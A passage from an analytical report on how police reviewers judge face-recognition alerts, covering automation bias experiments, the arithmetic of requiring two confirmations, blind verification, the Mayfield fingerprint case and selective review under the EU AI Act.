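Since second looks and certainty ratings did not help, one remaining option is to make mismatches less rare by planting known ones among the alerts. The experiments suggest that a few would not be enough. Weatherford and colleagues found that participants still leaned towards answering "same" when 20% of pairs were mismatches. Police in Perth would have had to add about 62 false alerts to the 292 actual alerts to reach that share. They would have needed to add 274 to reach half, the rate at which Papesh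 and Goldinger's participants missed only a quarter of mismatches.

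## How the system's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

Police reviewers usually know what the software has decided, unlike the volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. An alert means the software has found a match, and the screen may also show a similarity score or a place in a ranked list. Experiments show that people shift their judgement towards the software's answer even when it is wrong, which is a form of automation bias.

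The system's answer could shift the reviewer's response bias (*c*), so that they need less resemblance before saying "same". It could also lead them to compare the images more quickly, because the question already seems settled, or draw their attention to the features that match. Unlike a shift in bias, a hurried or one-sided comparison should reduce sensitivity (d′).

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

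Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which were of different people. A coloured label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved", imitating the screens that staff watch at automated passport gates. The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. Each of the three experiments had thirty students, who all knew that some labels would be wrong.

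In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but the students still caught more of the mismatches labelled "different" (69%) than of those labelled "same" (61%). In the second, the researchers told students to check each pair carefully, as a passport officer might. Students caught 70% of mismatches correctly labelled "different" but only 48% of those wrongly labelled "same", about what they would get by guessing.

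The third experiment built up students' trust in the labels by giving feedback on every answer in the first of three blocks and showing no wrong labels until the last. Wrong labels then reduced accuracy by 39 percentage points on mismatches and 25 points on matches. The larger figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that block. But the conditions resemble those of an officer whose alerts are nearly always correct. Students in this experiment also caught only 40% of the mismatches labelled "unresolved", compared with 63% and 69% in the other two experiments. They had apparently become more likely to answer "same" even when the system gave no answer, though feedback and rare mismatches can cause that shift without any labels.

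Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 volunteers, and excluded 33 who misjudged easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from a computer or from another human. Half the volunteers in these groups saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so any difference between the two halves came from the label.

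The table groups the results by label. The d′ and *c* values for Fysh and Bindemann are approximations calculated from their average percentages. A lower *c* means a stronger tendency to answer "same".

| Experiment | Label | True matches called "same" | Mismatches called "same" | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.2 | −0.30 |
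| | unresolved | 76% | 37% | 1.0 | −0.19 |
| | "different" | 72% | 31% | 1.1 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check | "same" | 85% | 52% | 1.0 | −0.54 |
| | unresolved | 74% | 31% | 1.1 | −0.07 |
| | "different" | 66% | 30% | 0.9 | +0.06 |
| Howard and colleagues | "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.2 | +0.05 |
| | none | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | +0.16 |
| | "different" | 66% | 17% | 1.4 | +0.27 |

In all three experiments, the label moved *c* and left d′ roughly unchanged. Howard and colleagues take this as evidence against an earlier suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have made people worse at telling the faces apart. A "same" label could still reduce sensitivity slightly, because the margins of error on d′ are wide.

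They also found that an identification influenced volunteers equally whether it was attributed to other people or to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications by other people (18%) than by a computer (8%). A reviewer who hears a colleague's opinion first may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's first.

Police officers do not review alerts that the system has marked "different", so the useful comparison for police work is between a "same" label and no label. The difference was modest in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, where people accepted 25% of mismatches labelled "same" and 19% of unlabelled ones, with overlapping margins of error. If a label shifted *c* by the same amount for the hardest pairs used by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers would accept about 25% of them instead of 21%.

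The effect was much larger when students checked labels that were usually right. Their *c* of −0.54 is close to the value assumed earlier for the reviewer in Perth who let through about four of nine false matches. Fysh and Bindemann's study, in which labels were mostly correct and mismatches were rare, is closer to the conditions in a police van than Howard and colleagues' study, but its participants were students with nothing at stake.

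When a reviewer is inclined to agree with the system, their agreement partly repeats its answer. A court that hears "the system matched him and an officer confirmed it" may count the same resemblance twice.

People seem to rely more on the system when the faces are difficult to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the software's decision swayed people more when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). A blurred still from a shop camera may well have the same effect, though they did not test one. Other identity details can also sway a comparison. In four experiments reported in *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, people who had just matched two names were more likely to say that the faces matched, even when told not to rely on the names. Matching two expiry dates had no such effect.

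### Scores and ranks in a candidate list

The best-known experiment on ranked candidate lists used fingerprints. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 lists from fingerprint search software into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. According to Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Inexperience cannot explain the effect, because these were trained examiners doing their ordinary work, unlike the participants in the face experiments here.

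Stewart and Kukucka tested for a similar effect with faces. They showed 149 people an image of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the resemblance to the robber at 4.2 for the face with the highest score, 3.6 for the middle one and 3.2 for the lowest. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Among people who picked someone, the choices were split about evenly between the three candidates.

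The candidate with the score of 98 always came first, so the score or the position could have raised the ratings. The faces weren't very similar to the robber's, which probably weakened any effect on choices. Even so, about 74% of participants picked an innocent man.

Personal details had a clearer effect on choices. In a second task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the military. People who picked someone chose the man with the criminal record 51% of the time, though each face was equally likely to be given that label. This result supports the Dutch police practice of hiding arrest records from the expert who reviews the candidate list.

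The most realistic test of displayed scores comes from Italy, where police search a database of more than ten million images. The software always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity, and shows a percentage for each. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) reproduced this interface for 180 untrained people, who each searched ten lists. Half of the lists did not contain the right person. Some participants saw the percentages, some saw them but were advised to disregard them, and some did not see them.

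Overall, the percentages made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but the layout did. People who saw a grid of faces on each screen were right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw one face at a time and 56% for those who saw four in a column. When the right person was missing, grid users picked a wrong face from 28% of lists, and the other two groups did so from about 40%.

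The percentages may have had an effect in one layout that is not visible in the average. Among people who saw one face at a time, wrong picks from lists without the right person rose from 24% with no percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% with the advice to ignore them. Among grid users, the corresponding figures were 31%, 30% and 22%. With only 20 people in each group, this pattern was not statistically significant, so it justifies a larger experiment but not yet a rule.

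### Person and system against the system alone

A person and a system can do better together than either alone if the person corrects the system's errors and defers to it when their own judgement is wrong. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes this possibility but calls the results so far "far from ideal". *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people saw a simulated system's decisions before they answered. Carragher and Hancock based the system on real software and added some errors to see who caught them. People became more accurate with its help, but on average they never reached the accuracy of the system alone.

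In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the same data with statistical models of how well a person and a system could work together, and described the results as suboptimal. The same pattern appeared in later experiments. The first row of the table covers part of the 2022 data, as reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). The last row comes from *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

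| Experiment | People | Person alone | Person with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, two experiments | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, the system made two errors in 40 pairs. Anyone who copied all its answers would also have made two, but participants made three or four on average. They must have overturned at least one or two correct answers on average, and more if they caught any of the system's mistakes. They seem to have expected this, since they knew the system was 95% accurate and only 12 of the 160 predicted that they would beat it.

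People who trusted the system gained more from it, with a median improvement of 10 points compared with 6.25 for those who did not. But trust helps mainly because it stops people from overturning correct answers. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, the students who had learned to trust the labels did worst when the labels were wrong. A police force that trains its staff to trust the software may raise their overall accuracy while making them less likely to notice when the software has misidentified someone.

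Hua and colleagues show more precisely when people defer to the system. Their participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds, recorded an answer, saw the system's answer and then made a final decision. When they had been guessing, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs where it was right and 33% of pairs where it was wrong. When they had been certain, they switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. How often they followed the system seems to have depended on their own doubt, and there was little sign that they could tell good advice from bad. The faces were gone by the time the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look again with that answer in mind.

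Altogether, the system's advice turned 1,513 wrong answers into right ones and 138 right answers into wrong ones. Corrections far outnumbered new errors because the system was wrong on only one pair in 13. People also kept roughly half of their wrong answers after seeing the correct one.

Reviewers can also learn to dismiss one kind of output. Howard and colleagues expect this at borders, where most of the system's non-matches have an innocent explanation, such as a poor photograph. Officers who keep finding such explanations may start to let through the occasional impostor whom the system correctly flagged as a non-match.

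Research on other kinds of decision has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve performance when the human alone was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

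In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed recommendations from a discriminatory system as often as those from one designed to be fair. Their oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. A better display of the system's answer would not change those priorities, and a detective who wants an arrest may have similar ones.

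These comparisons can make human checks on face matches look worse than they are. The face experiments in the table counted every error equally, and their systems answered both "same" and "different". If the alerts that police review were scored this way, a reviewer who rejected most of the false matches could still score lower than one who approved everything, by also rejecting too many true matches.

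Combining separate judgements might work better. In some studies, people and algorithms judged the same faces independently, and merging their answers with a formula produced better results than either achieved alone. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish this from the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews a decision the software has already made. To combine judgements this way, police would need reviewers to grade the resemblance before they learn the system's answer, and would need a formula that gives those grades some weight.

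### Changing what the reviewer sees

The simplest remedy is to hide the similarity score. The Italian experiment provides little evidence that this improves accuracy overall, although it may help people who view candidates one at a time. Telling reviewers to ignore a visible score seems worse than hiding it. In the one-at-a-time layout, participants given that instruction opened the side-by-side comparison 47 times on average, against 27 times for those who saw no percentages, and were no more accurate. Even when the score is hidden, the order of a ranked list shows which face the software rated most similar, and a live alert shows that the system found a match.

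Shuffling the candidates hides the software's ranking from the reviewer. The fingerprint experiment suggests that examiners would still favour the top of a shuffled list, but the print there would no longer be the software's closest lookalike, the one most likely to fool them. However, shuffling might also move the right person, whom good software usually ranks near the top, to position 40, by which point the reviewer is tired. None of these face experiments compared shuffled lists with ranked ones, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

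Police could also require reviewers to record a judgement before they see the system's answer. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the software's scores until then and documenting any change after the scores are revealed. Hua and colleagues used this sequence, and people still abandoned correct answers. Their experiment cannot show whether the sequence helped, because it had no comparison group that skipped the first judgement. Recording both judgements would still let an auditor find each of the 138 occasions on which someone was right and then followed the system into an error, which a log of final answers would show only as agreement.

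For live alerts, this works only if the reviewer cannot infer the system's answer from being asked, so police would have to mix in pairs that the system had not matched, or known false matches. Stewart and Kukucka propose a similar method for candidate lists, which is to add similar-looking people who cannot have committed the crime, for instance because they were already dead. Police line-ups likewise place the suspect among people known to be innocent, so that if a careless witness picks one of them, the mistake is obvious. On an ordinary candidate list, every face is a potential suspect, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed.

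Planted faces would make the system's implied "same" less informative and measure how often each reviewer accepts a false match. The measurement is the safer benefit, because it needs only enough planted cases for a reliable average over several months. Experiments on rare mismatches suggest that changing reviewers' leaning towards "same" would probably take far more. The planted pairs must also be as hard to spot as the software's real errors, or reviewers will pass the test and still miss the lookalikes.

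### What a duty of awareness can achieve

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Most of the experiments on labels already included a warning. Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some labels were wrong, and participants in the studies by Carragher and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues knew exactly how accurate the system was, but all these groups still followed wrong answers. Awareness may reduce the effect somewhat. Wrong labels lowered students' accuracy by 8 or 9 points when they were trying to ignore the labels, and by 18 to 22 when they were checking them. But those figures come from separate groups of 30 students, and the difference in their accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs could be due to chance.

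Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law places the duty on the system's provider, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. A software company can put a warning in its manual, but it does not decide how many alerts an officer handles in an hour or whether a sergeant objects to rejections. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that someone was biased, an authority would have to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and many decisions about loans or jobs have no agreed right answer.

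Face matching is easier in this respect, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. An authority could give a force's reviewers pairs of known identity, show the system's answer for half of them, and measure how much the answer changes the reviewers' judgements. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. If such a standard required this test, the provider could supply difficult false matches from its own software, and the deployer would have to show that its reviewers still reject them when the system labels them "same".

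## What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can stop a false match that the first has accepted, but can also stop a true one. How often each happens depends on how often the two reviewers agree. A second reviewer who always agrees with the first has no effect, but two reviewers who make mistakes on different faces can catch most of each other's errors.

### The arithmetic of two confirmations

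Suppose each reviewer says "same" to a proportion *p* of false matches. If their answers are unrelated, both say "same" to *p*² of them. The correlation *r* measures how far the answers go together. It is 0 when one reviewer's answer gives no clue to the other's, and 1 when the two always coincide. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), and *r* times that variance is the covariance, the amount by which joint acceptance exceeds *p*². The share of false matches that pass both reviewers is therefore

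*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

When *r* is 1, this equals *p*, the result for one reviewer alone. The same formula gives the share of true matches that both reviewers accept if *p* is instead their acceptance rate for true matches.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 40 are false. Each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, the rates Edakoth and colleagues found for untrained people on difficult pairs.

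| Who must say "same" | False matches passed, of 40 | True matches passed, of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 643 |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 2 | 431 |
| Both of two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 | 5 | 537 |
| At least two of three independent reviewers | 5 | 715 |

A second independent reviewer stops between six and seven more false matches and rejects 212 more true ones. With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, both numbers halve. The ratio stays at about 32 true matches rejected for each extra false match stopped, because correlation reduces both numbers by the same factor, 1 − *r* (assuming it is equally strong for both kinds of match). Whether 32 is too many depends on what follows an alert. Rejecting that many may be hard to justify to spare someone a short conversation in the street, but reasonable to keep an innocent person out of a cell.

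Police could also cut false matches by telling a single reviewer to be stricter, so adding a second reviewer needs to work better than that. Two independent reviewers let through two of the 40 false matches and 431 true ones. A single reviewer of the same skill, strict enough to let through only two false matches, would pass only about 310 true ones. At a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the advantage nearly disappears. The pair then passes five false matches and 537 true ones, while a single reviewer strict enough to pass only five false matches would pass about 520 true ones.

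The rule also works better with some reviewers than with others. Cara, the easily persuaded reviewer in the earlier example, accepts 98% of true matches and 50% of false ones. Two independent reviewers like her would pass 96% of true matches and 25% of false ones, halving the false matches accepted while losing hardly any true ones. Ben, who is wary, accepts 50% of true matches and 2% of false ones. Two reviewers like him would pass only 25% of true matches, to prevent an error that Ben seldom makes.

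A majority of three beats a single reviewer on both counts, but it passes more than twice as many false matches as requiring two reviewers to both confirm. Police would need the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which at these rates would happen in about 438 of the 1,000 cases. The loophole described earlier, in which police call in a third person after a split, therefore amounts to a majority vote and gives up much of the protection of requiring both confirmations.

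### Pairs that fool everyone

Two reviewers who work independently can still make the same mistakes, because some faces are harder than others. Suppose 30 of the 40 false matches are fairly easy, and each reviewer accepts 8% of them. The other ten show close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 60% of those. The average is still 21%, but both reviewers would accept nearly four of the same false matches, about twice as many as if all 40 were equally hard. Almost all of those would be lookalikes. The difference in difficulty alone gives their answers an *r* of about 0.31.

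Adding reviewers reduces errors on lookalike pairs only slowly. If a third person also had to confirm each match, about two false matches would still get through. A majority vote among three reviewers would be slightly worse than a single reviewer, because three people who each accept a lookalike 60% of the time will accept it by majority 65% of the time.

Pairs like these turn up in experiments. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, White, Burton and colleagues (2013) found that viewers consistently rated some photographs of different people as more alike than some photographs of the same person. They expected this on any test of unfamiliar faces, since two pictures of one person can differ more than pictures of two people. Strict thresholds leave mostly lookalikes to review, so reviewers of a very accurate system may well share more of their errors than reviewers of a poor one.

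The formula needs *r*, the correlation between two people's answers, separately for false matches and for true ones. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 between different people's ratings of the same 80 pairs, but half of those pairs were true matches and half were not. Two competent people will agree on most of such a set because both are right. At the accuracy of the participants in the paper's first experiment, two people whose errors were unrelated would still give yes-or-no answers that correlated at about 0.41 across the whole set. These correlations therefore can't be used as *r*, so the 0.5 in the table is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower or higher.

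### Averaging, voting and discussion

Most experiments with several reviewers average their ratings, count their votes, or let them talk and give one joint answer. None of the face experiments that follow required two people to confirm a match separately, so their gains in accuracy do not carry over directly to a rule that does.

White and colleagues first tested yes-or-no votes by combining 300 people's answers to 168 pairs of photographs in random groups. Individuals were right 89.9% of the time on average. Groups of four, deciding by majority, did better, and groups of 64 were right 99.5% of the time. Even among people who were poor at the task, a group of eight usually beat its best possible member.

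Groups of two did worse than one person. The researchers counted a tie as "same", so one mistaken "same" was enough to accept a false match. (The paper reports that pairs of people also did worse on true matches, but counting ties as "same" can only raise accuracy there, so this looks like a mistake in the write-up.) Requiring both people to answer "same" might have made the results much better for an innocent suspect. Individuals accepted about 12% of the different-person pairs and 92% of the true matches. If their errors had been independent, requiring two confirmations would have accepted 1.4% of the different-person pairs and 85% of the true matches.

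Ratings record how confident each reviewer is, so a hesitant "same" no longer cancels out a confident "different", as it would in a vote. In the last of their four studies, White and colleagues had 30 people rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The average AUC was 0.81 for one person, 0.88 for two, 0.94 for four and 0.97 for eight.

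The wording of the question made a large difference. Another 30 people rated how similar the photographs looked, and their AUC was 0.72 alone and 0.78 in pairs. Even in pairs, they did worse than a single person asked about identity. A police form that asks reviewers to grade "similarity" may therefore make them less accurate.

Averaging also helps with candidate lists. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave students 80 simulated passport applications, each with four faces that recognition software had picked. Averaging three people's ratings raised AUC from 0.873 to 0.941, and gains levelled off at about eight people. Teams of three drawn from the best scorers on earlier tests reached 0.963. Choosing good reviewers and averaging their ratings each raised AUC, but averaging raised it more.

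Some of these teams did better than their members' individual accuracy would predict, and the difference persisted a week later. It disappeared when the researchers measured sensitivity (d′) instead of accuracy, which points to response bias. They suggest that averaging two people's ratings balances a person who says "match" too readily against one who says it too seldom. A rule requiring two confirmations would not do this, because the more cautious reviewer's refusal would always block the match.

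AUC describes performance across every possible cut-off, but police must choose one. A team with a high AUC can still pass many false matches if the force sets the required average rating too low. With a high cut-off, the same team could protect innocent people better than two yes-or-no confirmations and lose fewer true matches. The force would need numerical ratings from each reviewer and a fixed rule for combining them, and the AI Act mentions neither.

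Kramer and Javorková (2024), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared several ways of combining people's "same" or "different" answers on three face tests. Going with the majority worked best. Giving extra weight to the answer whose supporters were more confident did not improve results, and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than others expect, reduced accuracy considerably. A police force with several reviewers may therefore gain little from complex weighting, though a majority vote needs at least three people to be useful.

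People also match faces more accurately when they discuss the photographs with someone than when they work alone. In Dowsett and Burton's *Unfamiliar Face Matching* (2015), students sat in twos at one screen, discussed each pair of photographs and agreed on an answer. They were more accurate than students who worked alone. They were also more accurate than students who gave their answers to an experimenter, so the presence of another person did not by itself explain the gain.

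The pairs' gain in accuracy might have come from deferring to the better partner. In a second experiment, with fairly easy photographs, the better member of each pair scored 90.6% alone and the two together scored 93.9%, a difference that could be chance. With harder photographs of male models, the better member scored 80.6% alone and the pair 86.7%, a clear improvement. But Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom of the Social Versus Non-social Crowd in Face Identification*, found that the more accurate partner's decisions predicted how well a pair would do, and that discussing the faces was no more accurate than averaging two people's separate ratings.

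This makes discussion hard to justify as a substitute for separate checks. If two people talk before answering, they leave one joint answer, and an auditor cannot tell whether one of them had doubts and gave way. If each records a rating first, the force can still combine the ratings and has a record of any disagreement. Discussion may be more useful in training. In Dowsett and Burton's experiments, the weaker partner did better alone after working in a pair, while the stronger partner's score did not change significantly. Some of that improvement could be chance, since a partner who scored badly the first time was likely to do better the next. A control group who always worked alone showed no such rise, but it had only 18 members.

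Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues note in *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* that combining two people's decisions can help or harm, depending on who they are. When decisions are averaged, a weak reviewer can make the result worse. Under a two-confirmation rule, a weak reviewer who approves everything does not make the result worse, but leaves the colleague to do all the checking.

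### Asking the same person again

A small force with one trained reviewer might ask that person to look twice. Carragher and Hancock tested this by having 113 people judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session, and 83 others judge them three times at roughly weekly intervals. Everyone used a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers averaged each person's repeated ratings and, for comparison, ratings from different people.

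The table gives the share of each kind of pair that they got right.

| Whose ratings | True matches, one session | Different people, one session | True matches, weekly | Different people, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first attempt | 85.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| One person, three attempts | 92.2% | 75.8% | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Two people | 89.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Three people | 95.2% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 84.8% |

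Having the same person repeat the judgements improved overall accuracy by two to four percentage points, and asking different people improved it more. Most of the gain came from recognising true matches. When the same person judged all the pairs three times in one session, the averaged answers correctly identified fewer different-person pairs than the first attempt had, which would have put an innocent suspect at slightly greater risk. Participants had become readier to say "same" as the session went on, and this partly carried over into the averages.

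Even averaging the judgements of two different people caught only one to four percentage points more of the different-person pairs than one person did. Requiring both people to confirm a match would have caught more of these pairs but recognised fewer true matches. If errors were independent, the rates in the first experiment would have been about 95% and 72% respectively. A force that wants a second reviewer mainly to protect people from false matches should therefore not assume that averaging will do this as well as it raises overall accuracy.

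The repeated answers also show how much a single check depends on chance. People scored about 81% on each attempt, but not on the same pairs. In the one-session experiment, they got only 65.5% of pairs right on all three attempts and changed their minds at least once on 36% of the different-person pairs. Whether a reviewer stops a given false match can therefore depend on when they see it. Ratings from one person's separate attempts correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, compared with just over 0.5 for different people, which helps explain why a second reviewer adds more than a second look by the same person. Kramer, Flanagan and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the inner crowd benefits both face and voice matching*, also found that averaging one person's two answers helped.

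In the University of Stirling's *New research suggests simple action could improve identity checks*, Carragher suggests that asking the same person to revisit a difficult decision could help where several trained reviewers are not available, but he adds that the effect needs study outside the laboratory. The participants were untrained, and with 80 pairs to judge they could hardly remember their earlier answers, whereas an examiner who has spent a day on one comparison will remember the answer. Examiners who follow a fixed procedure may also vary less from one attempt to the next, which would leave less random error for averaging to remove.

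The response scale matters as much when one person looks twice as when two people each look once. Two yes-or-no answers from the same person either agree, which adds nothing, or disagree, which leaves the matter open. If the second answer must also be "same" before police can act, the second look works like requiring confirmation from two reviewers whose judgments are highly correlated. It will stop some false matches, but also some true ones.

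### When each reviewer relies on the other

In studies where researchers combined people's answers afterwards, participants did not know they were part of a group, so they had no reason to leave the work to somebody else. Police reviewers, however, know that others share the task and may make less effort as a result, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Studies of people who monitor automated equipment suggest that it can undo much of the benefit of a second person.

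Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Crews missed unreported problems and followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

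Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, looked more directly at effort. People who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less often and detected fewer of its failures than people who were solely responsible for it. Critics expect two police reviewers to behave the same way.

Neither experiment used faces. A person who monitors equipment has to decide when to look, whereas an alert shows the reviewer two photographs and requires a response. The reviewer can still easily respond without comparing them properly.

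By the formula, two reviewers whose errors are independent could each loaf enough to accept 46% of false matches, instead of 21%, and together still let through no more than one careful reviewer. With *r* at 0.5, the limit is 32%. A second reviewer can therefore be worth having even if both slack off somewhat, but the margin is thin when they tend to miss the same faces. If they do slack off, a force that counts on two careful reviewers will overestimate its protection.

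Hiding the first reviewer's answer prevents the second from copying it, but each may still assume that the other will be careful. Holding reviewers accountable for their own errors might help more. For instance, supervisors could tell reviewers that some matches are deliberately false, then check who accepts them.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it with the FBI. The bureau's computer search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed. Mayfield was arrested in May as a material witness and held for two weeks. An expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to him, shortly before Spanish police matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane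 Daoud. Even a rule requiring four people to agree would not have protected Mayfield.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) traces the error first to an unusual similarity between the two men's fingerprints, which misled all four examiners. The FBI had searched a database of tens of millions of people, large enough to contain a very similar print from the wrong person. In the formula, *r* was close to 1 for this pair.

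The examiners then overestimated the resemblance. After finding several matching features, they began, under the influence of Mayfield's much clearer print, to see others in the unclear Spanish print that were not there. They also explained away differences that should have ruled him out. Anyone who repeats the comparison with both prints in view may make the same mistake. An examiner can guard against this by recording the features of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's.

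The second examiner knew that a colleague had already made an identification. That could have encouraged agreement, but it is impossible to tell from this case how much it did, because the prints were similar enough to mislead an examiner who did not know about the first identification. Blind verification might have helped, though the prints would still have looked alike.

Spanish police did make a separate check. In mid-April, more than three weeks before the arrest, they told the FBI that their own comparison had been negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and tried to persuade them. A rule that counts only confirmations would ignore this rejection, though it was the most valuable opinion anyone had given. If the rejection had obliged the FBI to stop and re-examine the print, the Spanish check could have prevented the arrest.

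### Verification without the first answer

Knowing a colleague's answer can lead a second reviewer to accept a few more false matches or many more. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the labels raised acceptance of false matches from 21% to about 25%. If a colleague's "same" had as much effect, two otherwise independent reviewers would pass 2.1 of the 40 false matches in the worked example instead of 1.8. A junior reviewer who always defers to a senior one would pass all eight that the senior had accepted. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* points out that earlier studies, which gave participants answers said to come from people or machines, had not examined participants' own ability to recognise faces. A force therefore cannot assume from those studies that a reviewer who is good at recognising faces will resist a colleague's opinion.

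The best-known evidence for blind verification comes from fingerprints. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Some pairs came from the same finger and others from different people with similar prints. Several examiners judged each pair without knowing the others' decisions, much as in a blind check.

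In one fingerprint study, examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people. Five examiners made these six errors, and no two made the same one, so a blind second examiner would have disagreed with every false match. Examiners far more often made the opposite error, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of them did this at least once. A second examiner would have exposed most of those errors too.

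This experiment is much closer to a two-confirmation rule than the experiments on averaging are, and its result favours the rule. However, six errors are too few to estimate reliably how often two examiners would make the same one. If errors were always independent, two examiners who each make one false match in a thousand comparisons would agree on one only once in a million, yet four examiners agreed on the false match in the Mayfield case. The examiners in the study also knew they were taking a test. The experiment supports using a second examiner who judges separately, but because no comparison group checked prints with a colleague's conclusion in view, it does not measure how much of the benefit comes from hiding that conclusion.

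Face reviewers cannot expect the same success rate, because the 21% error rate in the worked example is about 200 times the fingerprint examiners' rate. A second reviewer is far more likely to repeat a common error than a rare one. To measure this overlap directly, police would have to give the same known false matches to several of their reviewers and count how often two accept the same one.

A two-confirmation rule would not expose wrong exclusions, because it gives police no reason to send a rejected pair to a second examiner. Sending rejected pairs for review as well would recover some missed matches. It would also mean that the second examiner could no longer infer the first one's answer from being asked to review a pair.

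## Can review be directed to the cases that need it?

Having a second person check every match takes staff time and leads to some true matches being rejected, even when an error is very unlikely. Police might protect more people with the same staff by double-checking only the doubtful matches. That only works if they can tell which matches are doubtful before anyone knows which are wrong.

### How selective review works

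A police force using selective review first estimates the chance that each match is false, for instance from the similarity score, image quality and database size. It sends matches below a set cut-off to one reviewer and riskier ones to two reviewers or an expert. It then fully investigates a random sample of the matches that only one person reviewed, to check whether they were false as often as it had estimated.

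Where the AI Act's two-person rule applies, a police force could use this method only to add a third reviewer or an expert. If national law exempts the force from that rule, it could also use the method to go down to one reviewer.

To set the cut-off, the force can compare expected costs. A second review is worth adding when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost in labour, delay and wrongly rejected matches:

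*q* × *s* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *q*) × *t* × *M*.

Here *q* is the chance that a match is false although the first reviewer accepted it, *s* is the chance that the second reviewer stops a false match, and *H* is the harm of acting on one. *C* is the cost of the extra labour and delay, *t* is the chance that the second reviewer rejects a true match, and *M* is the loss when that happens. The second review pays for itself when *q* is above

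(*C* + *t* × *M*) / (*s* × *H* + *t* × *M*).

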